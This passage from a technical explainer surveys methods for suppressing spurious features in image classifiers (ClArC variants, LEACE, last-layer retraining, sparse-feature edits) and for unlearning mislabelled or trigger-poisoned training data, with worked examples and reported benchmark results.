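Removing the boundary direction does not help here, because the ruler still adds 2 to the score. Removing the mean difference cancels the ruler's effect but lowers the score for pale skin from 8 to 6, even in photographs without a ruler. The score drops because skin tone also varies along (1, 0). P-ClArC assumes that clean images do not vary along the artifact's direction, which is rarely true.

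### Teaching the head to ignore it

RR-ClArC (Right Reason ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, changes the head instead. During a short fine-tune, it adds a penalty to the ordinary label loss:

L = L_Y + λ (∇ₐ*h*(*a*) · *v*)²

Here *h* is the head's output, and the gradient ∇ₐ*h* measures how much it changes with each activation. The penalty is zero when a small step along *v* does not change the prediction. The method freezes the layer where *v* was fitted and all earlier layers, because training them would make *v* stop matching the artifact.

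In the example, both of the head's weights start at 1. With *v* = (1, 0), the penalty is λ times the square of the first weight, so a strong penalty pushes the first weight towards 0 and the second towards 2. At those values, the score is 4 for average skin and 8 for pale skin, with or without a ruler. Fine-tuning works here, unlike subtraction, because the head can learn to get skin tone from the second unit alone.

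Dreyer and colleagues tested these methods on four artifacts. They brightened the hand X-rays of one age group, hid a barely visible pattern in images of one type of skin lesion, and added timestamps to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish. The fourth was a natural correlation in CelebA, where people wearing collars rarely have blond hair. They also tested A-ClArC, which adds the artifact's direction to the activations during fine-tuning so that it stops being informative. All versions had ten epochs of fine-tuning. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy in percent on clean images, followed by its accuracy on images with the artifact:

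| | Bright X-rays | Hidden pattern | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

P-ClArC matched the fine-tuned correction on timestamps and nearly matched it on bright X-rays, but it failed badly on collars. It did even worse on skin lesions in another network, EfficientNet-B0, where clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. RR-ClArC was more dependable. In the same network, it raised accuracy on images with the hidden pattern from 62.9% to 75.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 78.7%. Its penalty also made VGG-16 training about 20% slower.

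RR-ClArC can also apply the penalty to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues used this to stop the model from treating timestamps as evidence for "tench", while letting it still use similar features to recognise digital clocks. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on clocks and related classes because they suppress the feature for every class.

The choice of direction matters for fine-tuning too. Pahde and colleagues put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a large skin-lesion collection, and corrected a ResNet-18 with RR-ClArC. Accuracy on timestamped images rose from 54% to 59% with a boundary direction and to 73% with the mean difference. But accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 82% with the boundary direction and to 76% with the mean difference.

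The results were weaker for a real artifact, the band-aids that appear in some ISIC2019 photographs. ResNet-18's accuracy on images with a pasted band-aid stayed at 79% whichever direction the researchers used. They suggest that the band-aid already had little effect on this network. The correction did change what VGG-16 responded to, reducing the share of the explanation heatmap that fell on the band-aid from 51% to 31%.

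### Correcting only when the artifact is present

Bareeva and colleagues reduce collateral damage by leaving most images uncorrected. Their method, R-ClArC (Reactive ClArC), runs the model once and applies P-ClArC only if a chosen condition holds. The condition can be that a detector finds the artifact, that the model predicts a class linked to it, or that both are true. Corrected images need a second pass through the head.

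One test used a model that had learned from deliberately mislabelled data. The researchers generated pictures of two kinds of bird, added a green box to a third of the training pictures of one kind, and labelled those pictures as the other kind. The trained models then usually gave the wrong answer whenever they saw the box. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean pictures, then on pictures with the box:

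| | Unedited | P-ClArC on every picture | P-ClArC if a detector finds the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 95.2 / 3.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 3.0 |

The reactive version worked almost perfectly in ResNet-18. Correcting every picture had damaged this network because clean birds of the second kind also scored high along the box's direction, so removing that direction pushed the network's predictions for them towards the first kind.

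In the other two networks, the reactive version preserved most of the clean accuracy but did not repair the fault, because the underlying subtraction failed and a detector cannot fix that. The heatmaps are misleading in this case, since the share of the VGG-16 heatmap falling on the box dropped from 22.7% to 9.9% while accuracy on pictures with the box also fell, from 27.3% to 3.0%.

Bareeva and colleagues also corrected models trained on ISIC2019 for three artifacts that occur naturally in it: band-aids, skin markers and reflections from bright lights. They tested the models on clean images and on images to which they had added a reflection:

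| Accuracy (%) | Unedited | Always correct | Correct for linked classes | Linked class and detected artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-18, reflection | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG-16, reflection | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 63.0 |

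Requiring both conditions kept clean accuracy within a point of the unedited model, but in two networks it recovered little of the accuracy lost to reflections. The detector probably missed many reflections. Using the predicted class alone was a better compromise because it improved accuracy on images with reflections in all three networks and needs no detector. However, it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images by almost seven points.

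The number of artifacts also matters. In another version of the bird test, with ten classes and ten background objects to suppress, correcting every picture for all ten objects cut ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%. Correcting only when both conditions were met kept it at 93.3%.

### Separating directions that overlap

Another way to limit the damage is to fit several directions together and push them apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, add a penalty to the formula that fits the directions:

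L = L_fit + α ‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

Each row of *C* is one concept's direction, scaled to length 1, so *CC*ᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. The operator can give extra weight to the pairs that overlap most.

An experiment on CelebA tested this with hair colour as the task. Timestamps were added to 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others. A white box was added to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so the ordinary direction for "timestamp" partly represented the box. P-ClArC with that direction helped slightly on timestamped test images but clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. With the separated direction, the model did well on both.

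This is encouraging, but it covers one network and one artificial artifact, and it tests the easier of two situations. The timestamp and the box overlapped because they occurred together in the training images, so separating them makes the estimated direction more accurate. In the earlier example, rulers and pale skin overlap because the network uses its first unit to represent both. A direction perpendicular to skin tone would be (1, −1), and removing it leaves the ruler's effect on the score unchanged.

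Erogullari and colleagues monitor whether a direction stays correct by checking how well it separates images with and without the concept. But Pahde and colleagues showed that a direction can separate the two groups very well and still point the wrong way. Bareeva and colleagues pasted the artifact into copies of the same image, which gives a more direct check.

### LEACE and the limits of its guarantee

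LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids having to choose between the two kinds of direction because it uses both. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive it as the smallest change to the activations that stops every linear classifier from detecting a feature. For a feature that is either present or absent, their formula is equivalent to

*a*′ = *a* − *s* · *u*ᵀ(*a* − *μ*) / (*u*ᵀ*s*), with *u* = Σ⁻¹*s*

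where *s* is the difference between the two groups' means, *μ* is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector *u* is a separating direction. LEACE uses it to measure how much of the feature is present, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference.

In the two-unit example, *u* is proportional to (1, −1) and *s* to (1, 0). If half of the photographs at each skin tone have rulers, LEACE moves average skin to (3, 2) and pale skin to (5, 4), with or without a ruler. The scores are then 5 and 9, which preserves the full difference of 4 between the skin tones. Every clean score rises by 1, but lowering the head's constant term by 1 can undo this.

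After the edit, both groups have the same average activation, so any linear predictor has the same average output for both. When the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, a predictor that always outputs this average does at least as well as one whose output varies around it, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess.

This guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. If rulers raised a unit's activation by 2 in half of the photographs containing them and lowered it by 2 in the other half, the mean would not change and LEACE would do nothing, but a later layer could easily detect the ruler. Belrose and colleagues therefore also describe a version that erases the feature again at every layer. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the means and covariance, so small traces of the feature may remain in new images.

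The guarantee also does not ensure fair treatment within each class. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, and then used them to predict each person's profession. For each profession, they compared the shares of women and men who were correctly recognised. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

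*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a conflict is unavoidable when the feature and the class occur together. The paper uses chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task is to recognise a collapsed lung, and the unwanted feature is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

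Suppose that a collapsed lung raises a linear score by *d*, and that a tube shifts the score by *m*. LEACE makes the average score the same with and without tubes, so

0.88*d* + *m* = 0.11*d*

which gives *m* = −0.77*d*. The tube now counts heavily against the diagnosis. A patient with a tube and a collapsed lung scores only 0.23*d* above a patient with neither. Someone repairing a shortcut usually wants *m* to be zero, so that a tube makes no difference between patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE overshoots this target because it also removes the part of the tube's signal that comes from the disease.

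He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the means separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Fitting it requires diagnosis and tube labels for each training image, but applying it to new images requires neither. In their tests, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and tubes were not much easier to detect within each diagnosis than under LEACE. They aimed to protect private information in shared data, so they did not test whether TC-LEACE makes a biased classifier more reliable in another hospital. It still looks like a better starting point than LEACE when the shortcut is strongly tied to the class.

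### Refitting only the last layer

All of these methods require the operator to identify a direction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that balanced data can make that step unnecessary. They argue that a network trained on biased data often learns the real features as well as the spurious ones, but its last layer gives them the wrong weights. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), refits only the last layer, using a small dataset in which every combination of class and spurious feature is equally common.

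In the two-unit example, a linear head fitted to such balanced data would learn weights of 0 and 2, the same result as RR-ClArC, and no one would need to compute a direction. DFR differs in this use of balanced data from refitting a CBM's label predictor on the original training set, which brought the deleted background back through other concepts.

The drawback of DFR is that someone has to label the spurious feature in each image and find enough examples of the rare combinations. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds over land, so a sample balanced across the four combinations of bird and background could contain at most 224 different photographs. Like reweighting, DFR cannot work if a combination is missing altogether. The main practical advantage of the ClArC methods and LEACE is that an operator could still estimate a direction for the spurious feature from other images.

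Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method that doesn't need these labels. It sets aside a random part of the training data and refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, because these are often exceptions to the spurious rule. Wrongly labelled examples also tend to have a high loss, so this method could amplify label errors unless someone corrects them first. In a later comparison, DFR had the best average performance across many benchmarks where the spurious features were unknown.

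However, retraining the last layer is not sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations on some data. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on data that included medical images. They found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but that the refitted model is still susceptible to spurious correlations. A last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so if one feature mixes a ruler with the shape of a mole, no choice of weight will separate them.

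Concept directions can also help balance a dataset. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, divide the training images into clusters and flag a concept as spurious if its link to a class varies widely between clusters. If beds appear mostly with cats, their method blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs and continues training. They report gains of 7.5% on an object-recognition task and 9.6% on a skin-lesion task over earlier methods. This changes the whole training process, so it takes more computation than refitting one layer.

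A last-layer refit is the obvious baseline for the other edits, but the tests by Dreyer, Bareeva, Erogullari and their colleagues do not include it. Their results therefore show which ClArC method works best, but not whether an operator with balanced data needs any of them.

### Editing sparse features

An operator may not know which feature to remove, in which case there are no examples from which to fit a direction. A sparse autoencoder can propose candidates. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active for any one input:

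*a*(*x*) ≈ *b* + Σₖ *f*ₖ(*x*) *d*ₖ

Here *d*ₖ is a learned direction, *f*ₖ(*x*) is how strongly it is active, and *b* is a constant. People work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use such features to repair classifiers built on language models. Their method, SHIFT, identifies the features that influence the classifier's output and sets to zero those that a person judges irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells doctors from nurses partly by gender. A reviewer would keep features about medical work and remove one that responds to "she" and "her".

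Setting a feature to zero subtracts *f*ₖ(*x*)*d*ₖ from the activations. Like reactive correction, this changes nothing for inputs where the feature is inactive, but it doesn't need a separate detector. It does need the autoencoder to have learned a feature that represents only the unwanted concept. If the "she" feature also responds to hospital wards, removing it will remove useful information too. Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT made a classifier generalise better, but the method relies on the reviewer to recognise every feature that carries the unwanted signal.

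For vision-language models, the concepts can have names from the start. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, had a multimodal language model list the concepts in a set of images, then expressed each image's CLIP representation *z* as a sparse mixture of the concepts' text vectors:

minimise ‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + λ Σₖ *w*ₖ, with every *w*ₖ ≥ 0

The columns of *C* are the text vectors, and *w*ₖ is the amount of concept *k* in the image. To make CLIP forget airplanes, for example, ICED sets the weights for "airplane" and its synonyms to zero and rebuilds the representation from the remaining concepts, such as the sky. It then fine-tunes the image encoder for five epochs with three losses, which remove the target concept, keep each image's representation close to its rebuilt version, and preserve accuracy on other images.

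The researchers tested combinations of these losses on CIFAR-10, with ImageNet as a check on general ability:

| Accuracy (%) | Airplanes | Other CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.1 | 66.6 | 53.8 |
| Forgetting loss only | 0.0 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| Forgetting and rebuilt images | 0.0 | 55.9 | 49.6 |
| Forgetting and other images | 0.0 | 70.9 | 41.8 |
| All three | 1.2 | 74.6 | 52.0 |

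The forgetting loss alone removed airplanes but did a lot of damage elsewhere. This may be because its printed formula uses the representation rebuilt from all the concepts, without singling out the target concept. The concept decomposition is most useful for limiting this damage. Adding the rebuilt images to the other two losses raised ImageNet accuracy from 41.8% to 52.0%.

In the same test, ICED scored 97.4 and plain fine-tuning 42.0 on a summary measure that combines forgetting with accuracy on everything else. ICED's lead over CLIP-LIP, the strongest specialised method it was compared with, was much less consistent. CLIP-LIP did not make the smaller of two CLIP models forget airplanes at all, but on the larger one it scored 95.7 against ICED's 96.8.

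These tests measure whether a model forgets a kind of object, which is a different problem from removing a shortcut. A model that relies on water to recognise gulls should stop doing so but still be able to recognise water. The comparison also leaves out the alternative that takes the least compute, erasing the "airplane" direction from CLIP's image representations with LEACE. This requires a single closed-form calculation and no fine-tuning, so a method that takes five epochs should be shown to work better.

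## Unlearning when the bad data is only partly known

Checks for bad data rarely find all of it. If the missed errors are random, they matter little, because a short fine-tune on the remaining data recovers much of the lost accuracy, and accuracy improves steadily as more errors are found. If the errors follow a pattern, the ones left behind can preserve the fault, and even retraining from scratch may not remove it. Researchers have developed several repairs for this situation, but tested them on ordinary image classifiers, which predict a class without any named concepts.

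### When every wrong label is known

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. It began as a way to honour privacy requests. The examples to remove form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, compared five unlearning methods as repairs for wrong class labels:

- **Gradient ascent** raises the loss on the forget set and does not use the retain set.
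- **Fine-tuning** continues training on the retain set alone, so the wrong associations fade because nothing reinforces them.
- **Random relabelling** gives every image in the forget set a random label, then fine-tunes on both sets.
- **SalUn** finds the weights that matter most to the forget set. It uses those weights to raise the loss on the forget set and trains the others on the retain set.
- **MUNBa** treats forgetting and retaining as two sides in a bargaining problem, and chooses each step to balance their gradients.

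Each method ran for 10 epochs on a ResNet-18. The experiments covered four kinds of artificial error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Symmetric errors replace a label with any other class at random, and asymmetric errors replace it with a similar-looking class. Instance-dependent errors are more likely on some images than on others. Open-set errors are images that belong to none of the classes. A fifth test used Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs in which about 20% of the labels are wrong.

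| | CIFAR-10, asymmetric errors at a 40% rate | Food-101N | Food-101N, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.36% | 71.30% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 89.53% | 71.19% | 9 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.79% | 72.84% | 36 |
| Random relabelling | 92.39% | 73.10% | 41 |
| SalUn | 92.58% | 72.86% | 45 |
| MUNBa | 92.19% | 72.75% | 91 |
| Retrained without the wrong labels | 93.27% | 74.19% | 422 |

On Food-101N, random relabelling took a tenth as long as retraining and recovered about 62% of the accuracy that retraining gained, leaving it 1.09 points behind. The results come from a single run, so the small differences between the four best methods mean little.

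The methods differed more clearly on instance-dependent errors. At a 30% error rate on CIFAR-100, random relabelling reached 65.1% and fine-tuning 61.4%. At 50%, random relabelling stayed within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. Santana and Cordeiro suggest that errors tied to an image's content become part of the network's features, so actively disrupting them helps. They credit relabelling for this, but SalUn did about as well, and they describe it as raising the loss on the wrong labels instead of replacing them.

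MUNBa outperformed the other methods only when errors were extremely common. With 80% symmetric errors on CIFAR-10, it reached 79.7%, while fine-tuning, random relabelling and SalUn reached 76% to 77%. For most other class-label errors, fine-tuning is a sensible first choice because it is simple and needs no special treatment of the forget set.

### When cleaning makes the model worse

Retraining on cleaned data does not always improve a model. Santana and Cordeiro replaced 30% of CIFAR-10's training images with pictures from CIFAR-100 and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. The model trained on this mixture scored 95.11% on the test set. Retraining without the CIFAR-100 pictures lowered the score to 93.77%. Gradient ascent was the best unlearning method, at 95.03%, because it changed the model least.

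The foreign pictures probably did little harm because every genuine CIFAR-10 image kept its correct label. A wardrobe labelled "frog" does not contradict any photograph of a frog, and random labels do not favour one class over another. The pictures also helped the network learn edges, textures and shapes. Deleting them removed that benefit and shrank the training set by 30%.

This explanation is plausible, but some of the figures look wrong. The unedited model also scored exactly 95.11% when foreign pictures replaced 60% of the training set, which left only 20,000 genuine images instead of 35,000. Accuracy should have fallen at least slightly. In another test, 30% of the images were foreign and another 30% had wrong labels. Retraining without either group again leaves 20,000 correctly labelled images, so the retrained model should score nearly the same in both tests, but it scored 75.64%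 in this one and 90.98% in the one with 60% foreign pictures.

In the mixed test, Santana and Cordeiro recommend random relabelling and SalUn because both beat retraining, but their scores of about 89.3% only matched the unedited model's. An operator should therefore compare any repaired model with the unedited model, as well as a retrained one, on trusted test images.

### The identified fraction

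All of these tests assumed a complete list of errors. Santana and Cordeiro also tested fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa with only part of the list, from 25% upwards, on symmetric errors. Accuracy rose steadily as the list grew, and even a partial list brought a substantial gain. They did not test lists that wrongly include correct labels, as lists from real error detectors do.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, made the incomplete list the centre of the problem. Corrective unlearning means removing the harm done by bad training data when only some of that data is known. If *S*ₘ is the set of all bad examples and *S*_f is the part that someone has found, the identified fraction is

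α = |*S*_f| / |*S*ₘ|

Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are bad. A reviewer who carefully checks a random 5,000 images will find about 50 of the bad ones, so α, the share of bad images that are known, is about 10%. Goel and colleagues assume that the known examples are a random sample like this. They judge a repair by the model's accuracy on the kind of input that the bad data affects and, separately, on everything else.

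In privacy work, the operator knows exactly which records to remove. The ideal result is a model retrained without those records, and unlearning is meant to reach it with less computation. But if only 50 of 500 bad images have been identified, a model retrained without those 50 would still learn from the other 450. Influence-based edits to concept bottleneck models (CBMs) approximate the same retrained model, so they have the same limitation.

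Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of bad data. In the first, they added a small white patch to the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images and labelled them all class zero. A model trained on this data predicts class zero whenever an image contains the patch, called a trigger. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 images in total. Annotators can make this mistake by accident if their guidelines do not explain how to tell two classes apart. Goel and colleagues ran similar tests on CIFAR-100, where they swapped maple and oak labels.

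Deletion affects the two faults differently. Deleting a fraction α of the mislabelled cats lowers the share of the remaining cats labelled "dog" to (1 − α)/(2 − α). Deleting patched examples leaves fewer of them, but does not make the rest less consistent.

| Identified fraction | Remaining cats labelled "dog" | Remaining patched images labelled "class zero" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 500 of 500 |
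| 50% | 33% | 250 of 250 |
| 80% | 17% | 100 of 100 |
| 90% | 9% | 50 of 50 |
| 100% | 0% | none left |

The experiments fit this pattern. Retraining separated cats from dogs better as the identified fraction of the bad data rose. It did not reduce the patch's effect until more than 80% of the patched images had been identified, because a hundred patched images in a training set of 50,000 were enough to teach the model the rule again. Fine-tuning on the remaining data failed for the same reason.

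In the cats and dogs example, correcting the known wrong labels would work better than deleting the mislabelled examples. If half the errors are identified, deletion leaves 33% of the remaining cats mislabelled, while correction leaves 25% of all the cats mislabelled. Goel and colleagues do not test this because they assume that correct labels are often unavailable.

### Dampening a few weights

In the comparison, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) removed the trigger with only 10% of the patched images identified. SSD measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight on the forget set and on the retain set. If the ratio of forget-set to retain-set sensitivity exceeds a threshold, SSD divides the weight by a number proportional to that ratio. It does no further training, so the undiscovered patched images cannot restore the fault. SSD took 1.8 minutes, while retraining took 50.

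In the trigger tests, SSD also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. The results depended heavily on the threshold and the dampening strength, and Goel and colleagues report the best of many settings.

SSD brought no improvement on the confused classes, whatever fraction of the bad data was identified. The sensitivity ratios suggest why. For the patch, a few weights had ratios around 800, so shrinking them broke the link between the patch and class zero. For cats and dogs, no ratio reached 200, and the confusion was spread across many weights, which the network presumably also uses to recognise fur, ears and other useful features.

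A second reason is probably that shrinking weights can remove a bad association but cannot supply missing information. A model with a trigger can already classify the image beneath the patch, so removing the association is enough. A model trained on the confused classes has never had a reliable signal for telling cats from dogs, since half of each group had the other's label.

The number of classes also affects how well unlearning works. SCRUB, another method in the comparison, pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set and then trains on the rest. It struggled on CIFAR-10 when only a small fraction of the bad data had been identified, but did much better on PCam, a set of lymph node scans with or without cancer. Ruling out a wrong label leaves only the right one when there are two classes, as in PCam, but leaves nine possibilities when there are ten, as in CIFAR-10.

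The method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also works when only a small fraction of the bad data is identified. It takes one step that raises the loss on the known bad examples, resets the weights most closely tied to them, and fine-tunes on the remaining data. This restored high accuracy on patched CIFAR-10 images when 10% of them were identified. However, the test used only 100 patched images, a fifth as many as the main test by Goel and colleagues, so fewer unidentified ones remained in the fine-tuning data to restore the trigger's effect.

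### Redirecting the errors that remain

The two faults need opposite treatments. Training on the retain set repairs general accuracy but can restore a trigger, while avoiding the retain set keeps the trigger out but leaves the model damaged. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, describe the problem on two scales, discovery rate (the identified fraction) and regularity (how much the bad examples have in common). Regularity is low for random wrong labels, medium for two confused classes and high for a trigger.

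An undiscovered error can affect more images if it follows a regular pattern. A random wrong label mostly affects the model's answer for that one image, while a patched image teaches a rule that applies to every other image with the patch. The errors in Santana and Cordeiro's tests were random, which explains why the partial lists worked well.

REM allows the network to relearn the undiscovered errors, but tries to confine them to a part that it can throw away. It has four steps:

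1. **Expand.** Add new channels with random weights to the network's layers.
2. **Remove.** Raise the loss on the known bad examples, using only the original part of the network. Stop when accuracy on their wrong labels falls below a set level.
3. **Repair and redirect.** Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the bad examples. Every image passes through the original part and through its own random selection of the new channels. The known bad examples all share one selection.
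4. **Drop.** Delete the new channels and keep the original part.

The removal step maximises

(2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the current loss on the bad examples divided by their loss at the start, and β is a constant. Plain gradient ascent pushes equally hard however high the loss gets. Here the push weakens as the loss rises, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

In the third step, the shared channels are the easiest place for the network to store what the known bad examples have in common. REM keeps raising the loss on those examples in the original part, which makes it hard for the network to relearn the fault there. Undiscovered bad examples use other random selections of channels, which overlap only partly with the shared one. Schoepf and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that more flexible selections could bring the undiscovered examples closer to the known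 ones.

They tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad examples, at all three levels of regularity and with 10% to 100% of the bad examples identified. The table gives averages over all 30 combinations. The first column is the share of bad training images that the repaired model classified under their true labels. The last column is the product of the first two.

| | Bad images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images | Combined score |
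|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |
| Retrained without the known bad examples | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 |
| REM's removal step alone | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |

REM used the same settings throughout, which is useful when an operator does not know what kind of fault the data contains. It also scored highest, at 73.3, with a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers, although gradient ascent was closer there, at 67.1.

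Redirection accounts for only a small part of the improvement, although Schoepf and colleagues call it essential. A version that replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, while still raising the loss on the known bad examples, scored 69.8. This combination accounts for most of REM's lead over the removal step alone. It would also be easier to build, since it needs no extra channels.

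The same comparison includes a preventive method, example-tied dropout. During the original training, it gives each example its own small set of units, where the network can store that example's peculiarities, and drops those units afterwards. It scored 50.1 without any list of bad examples, slightly more than retraining with a partial list. It works on random errors but not on triggers, because the network learns a shared pattern in the units that all examples use.

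### Subtracting the errors without the training data

Every method so far needs at least some of the original training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) introduces CUTS, a repair for cases where that data is gone. The operator must know what kind of error affected the training labels and have a small set of similar images to stand in for the originals.

CUTS makes the fault worse on purpose, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. For random label errors, the operator gives the stand-in images random wrong labels and briefly fine-tunes the faulty model on them. If θ is the original set of weights and θ_proxy is the set after this fine-tuning, the repaired weights are

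θ_new = θ − α(θ_proxy − θ)

Here α sets the size of the correction, not the identified fraction. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 1.6 during fine-tuning and α is 1.5, the repaired weight is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 2.6. The method assumes that learning from correct labels and learning from wrong labels move the weights in largely separate directions, and that the stand-in images reveal the direction for wrong labels.

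The right α depends on how bad the original labels were. For a trigger, CUTS picks the smallest value at which no more than 1% of patched stand-in images get the trigger's class. The repair of wrong labels can't be checked this directly because the operator has no correct labels to compare with, so CUTS tries values from 0.05 to 4 and measures how well the model groups the stand-in images. For each image, it calculates the share of nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer that get the same predicted class. Noisy labels make the classes overlap, so this share should rise as the repair takes effect.

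A model that gave every image the same class would score a perfect 1 on this test, so CUTS subtracts a penalty for missing classes:

score = agreement − max(0, *r* − *V*)/*r*

where *r* is the number of classes that should appear and *V* is the number that the model predicts often enough. With ten classes, a model that always answers "frog" gets 1 − 9/10 = 0.1.

### How well subtraction works

Mozafari and colleagues used 2% of the training images (1,000 for CIFAR-10) as stand-ins. They compared CUTS with fine-tuning on the same images with correct labels. They also tested scaled activation projection, from *SAP* (2024), which changes the weights so that each layer's activations align with those produced by clean examples, on the theory that fitting wrong labels creates spurious activations.

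The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two models started from CLIP's pretrained image encoder, and the third from random weights.

| | CLIP, 60% symmetric errors | CLIP, 40% asymmetric errors | ResNet-18, 40% symmetric errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 51.9% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
| SAP | 72.0% | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| CUTS | 91.8% | 95.5% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuned on correct labels | 94.2% | 96.4% | 69.2% |
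| Trained without the wrong labels | 98.4% | 98.4% | 87.4% |

CUTS did well on CLIP for a method given no correct labels, closing about 69% of the gap between the unedited model and one trained on clean data across all the label-error tests. It closed only 27% for networks that started from random weights, and the other methods also did worse on these networks. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which seems to keep the directions for correct and incorrect learning further apart.

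A control experiment supports this explanation. Moving CLIP's weights by the same distance in a random direction barely changed its accuracy, which shows that the direction found by CUTS matters. The same random move in the ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy from 60.0% to 9.9%, no better than guessing, so any subtraction in such a network risks destroying something useful.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAP, which normally chooses training examples with a low loss because they are likely to have correct labels. Without the training data, it had to use the stand-in images, which Mozafari and colleagues suspect weakened it. On the networks with random starting weights, SAP closed 27% of the gap on average, about the same as CUTS.

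CUTS also worked on real errors, raising accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3% on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. It treated the errors as random, although the real ones probably follow a more complex pattern. Fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images reached 71.6%, nearly twice the gain. For an operator who can afford it, having an expert label 1,000 images is usually the better choice.

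Triggers are an exception. Fine-tuning on correct labels left the trigger almost fully active because no clean image contained the patch to contradict the rule. CUTS removed the trigger from CLIP with little loss of accuracy in most tests. It did more damage to a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, where accuracy on clean images fell from 90.3% to 69.2% with patches on 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

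An operator who still has the pretrained weights from before the faulty training can use an even simpler repair. Mozafari and colleagues moved CLIP's weights in small steps along a straight line from their pretrained values to their final ones. Accuracy on correctly labelled images rose first, and the model fitted the wrong labels only near the end. Stopping partway therefore gives a better model, and a small set of correctly labelled images is enough to find the best point.

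### What would change with concept labels

None of these experiments includes a concept predictor, so their results do not transfer directly to CBMs. Refitting *f* is still the simplest repair for wrong class labels under sequential training. Wrong concept labels affect *g*, which is usually a deep network like those in the experiments, but concept labels differ from class labels in ways that affect the choice of repair.

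The most important difference is that a concept label is usually yes or no, so a reviewer who knows that "black wing: absent" is wrong also knows that the correct label is "present". The operator can then fine-tune *g* on the corrected entry, and has no reason to make it forget the example or to train it on a random label, which would be wrong half the time. If nobody can check an entry, the operator can leave it out of the concept loss.

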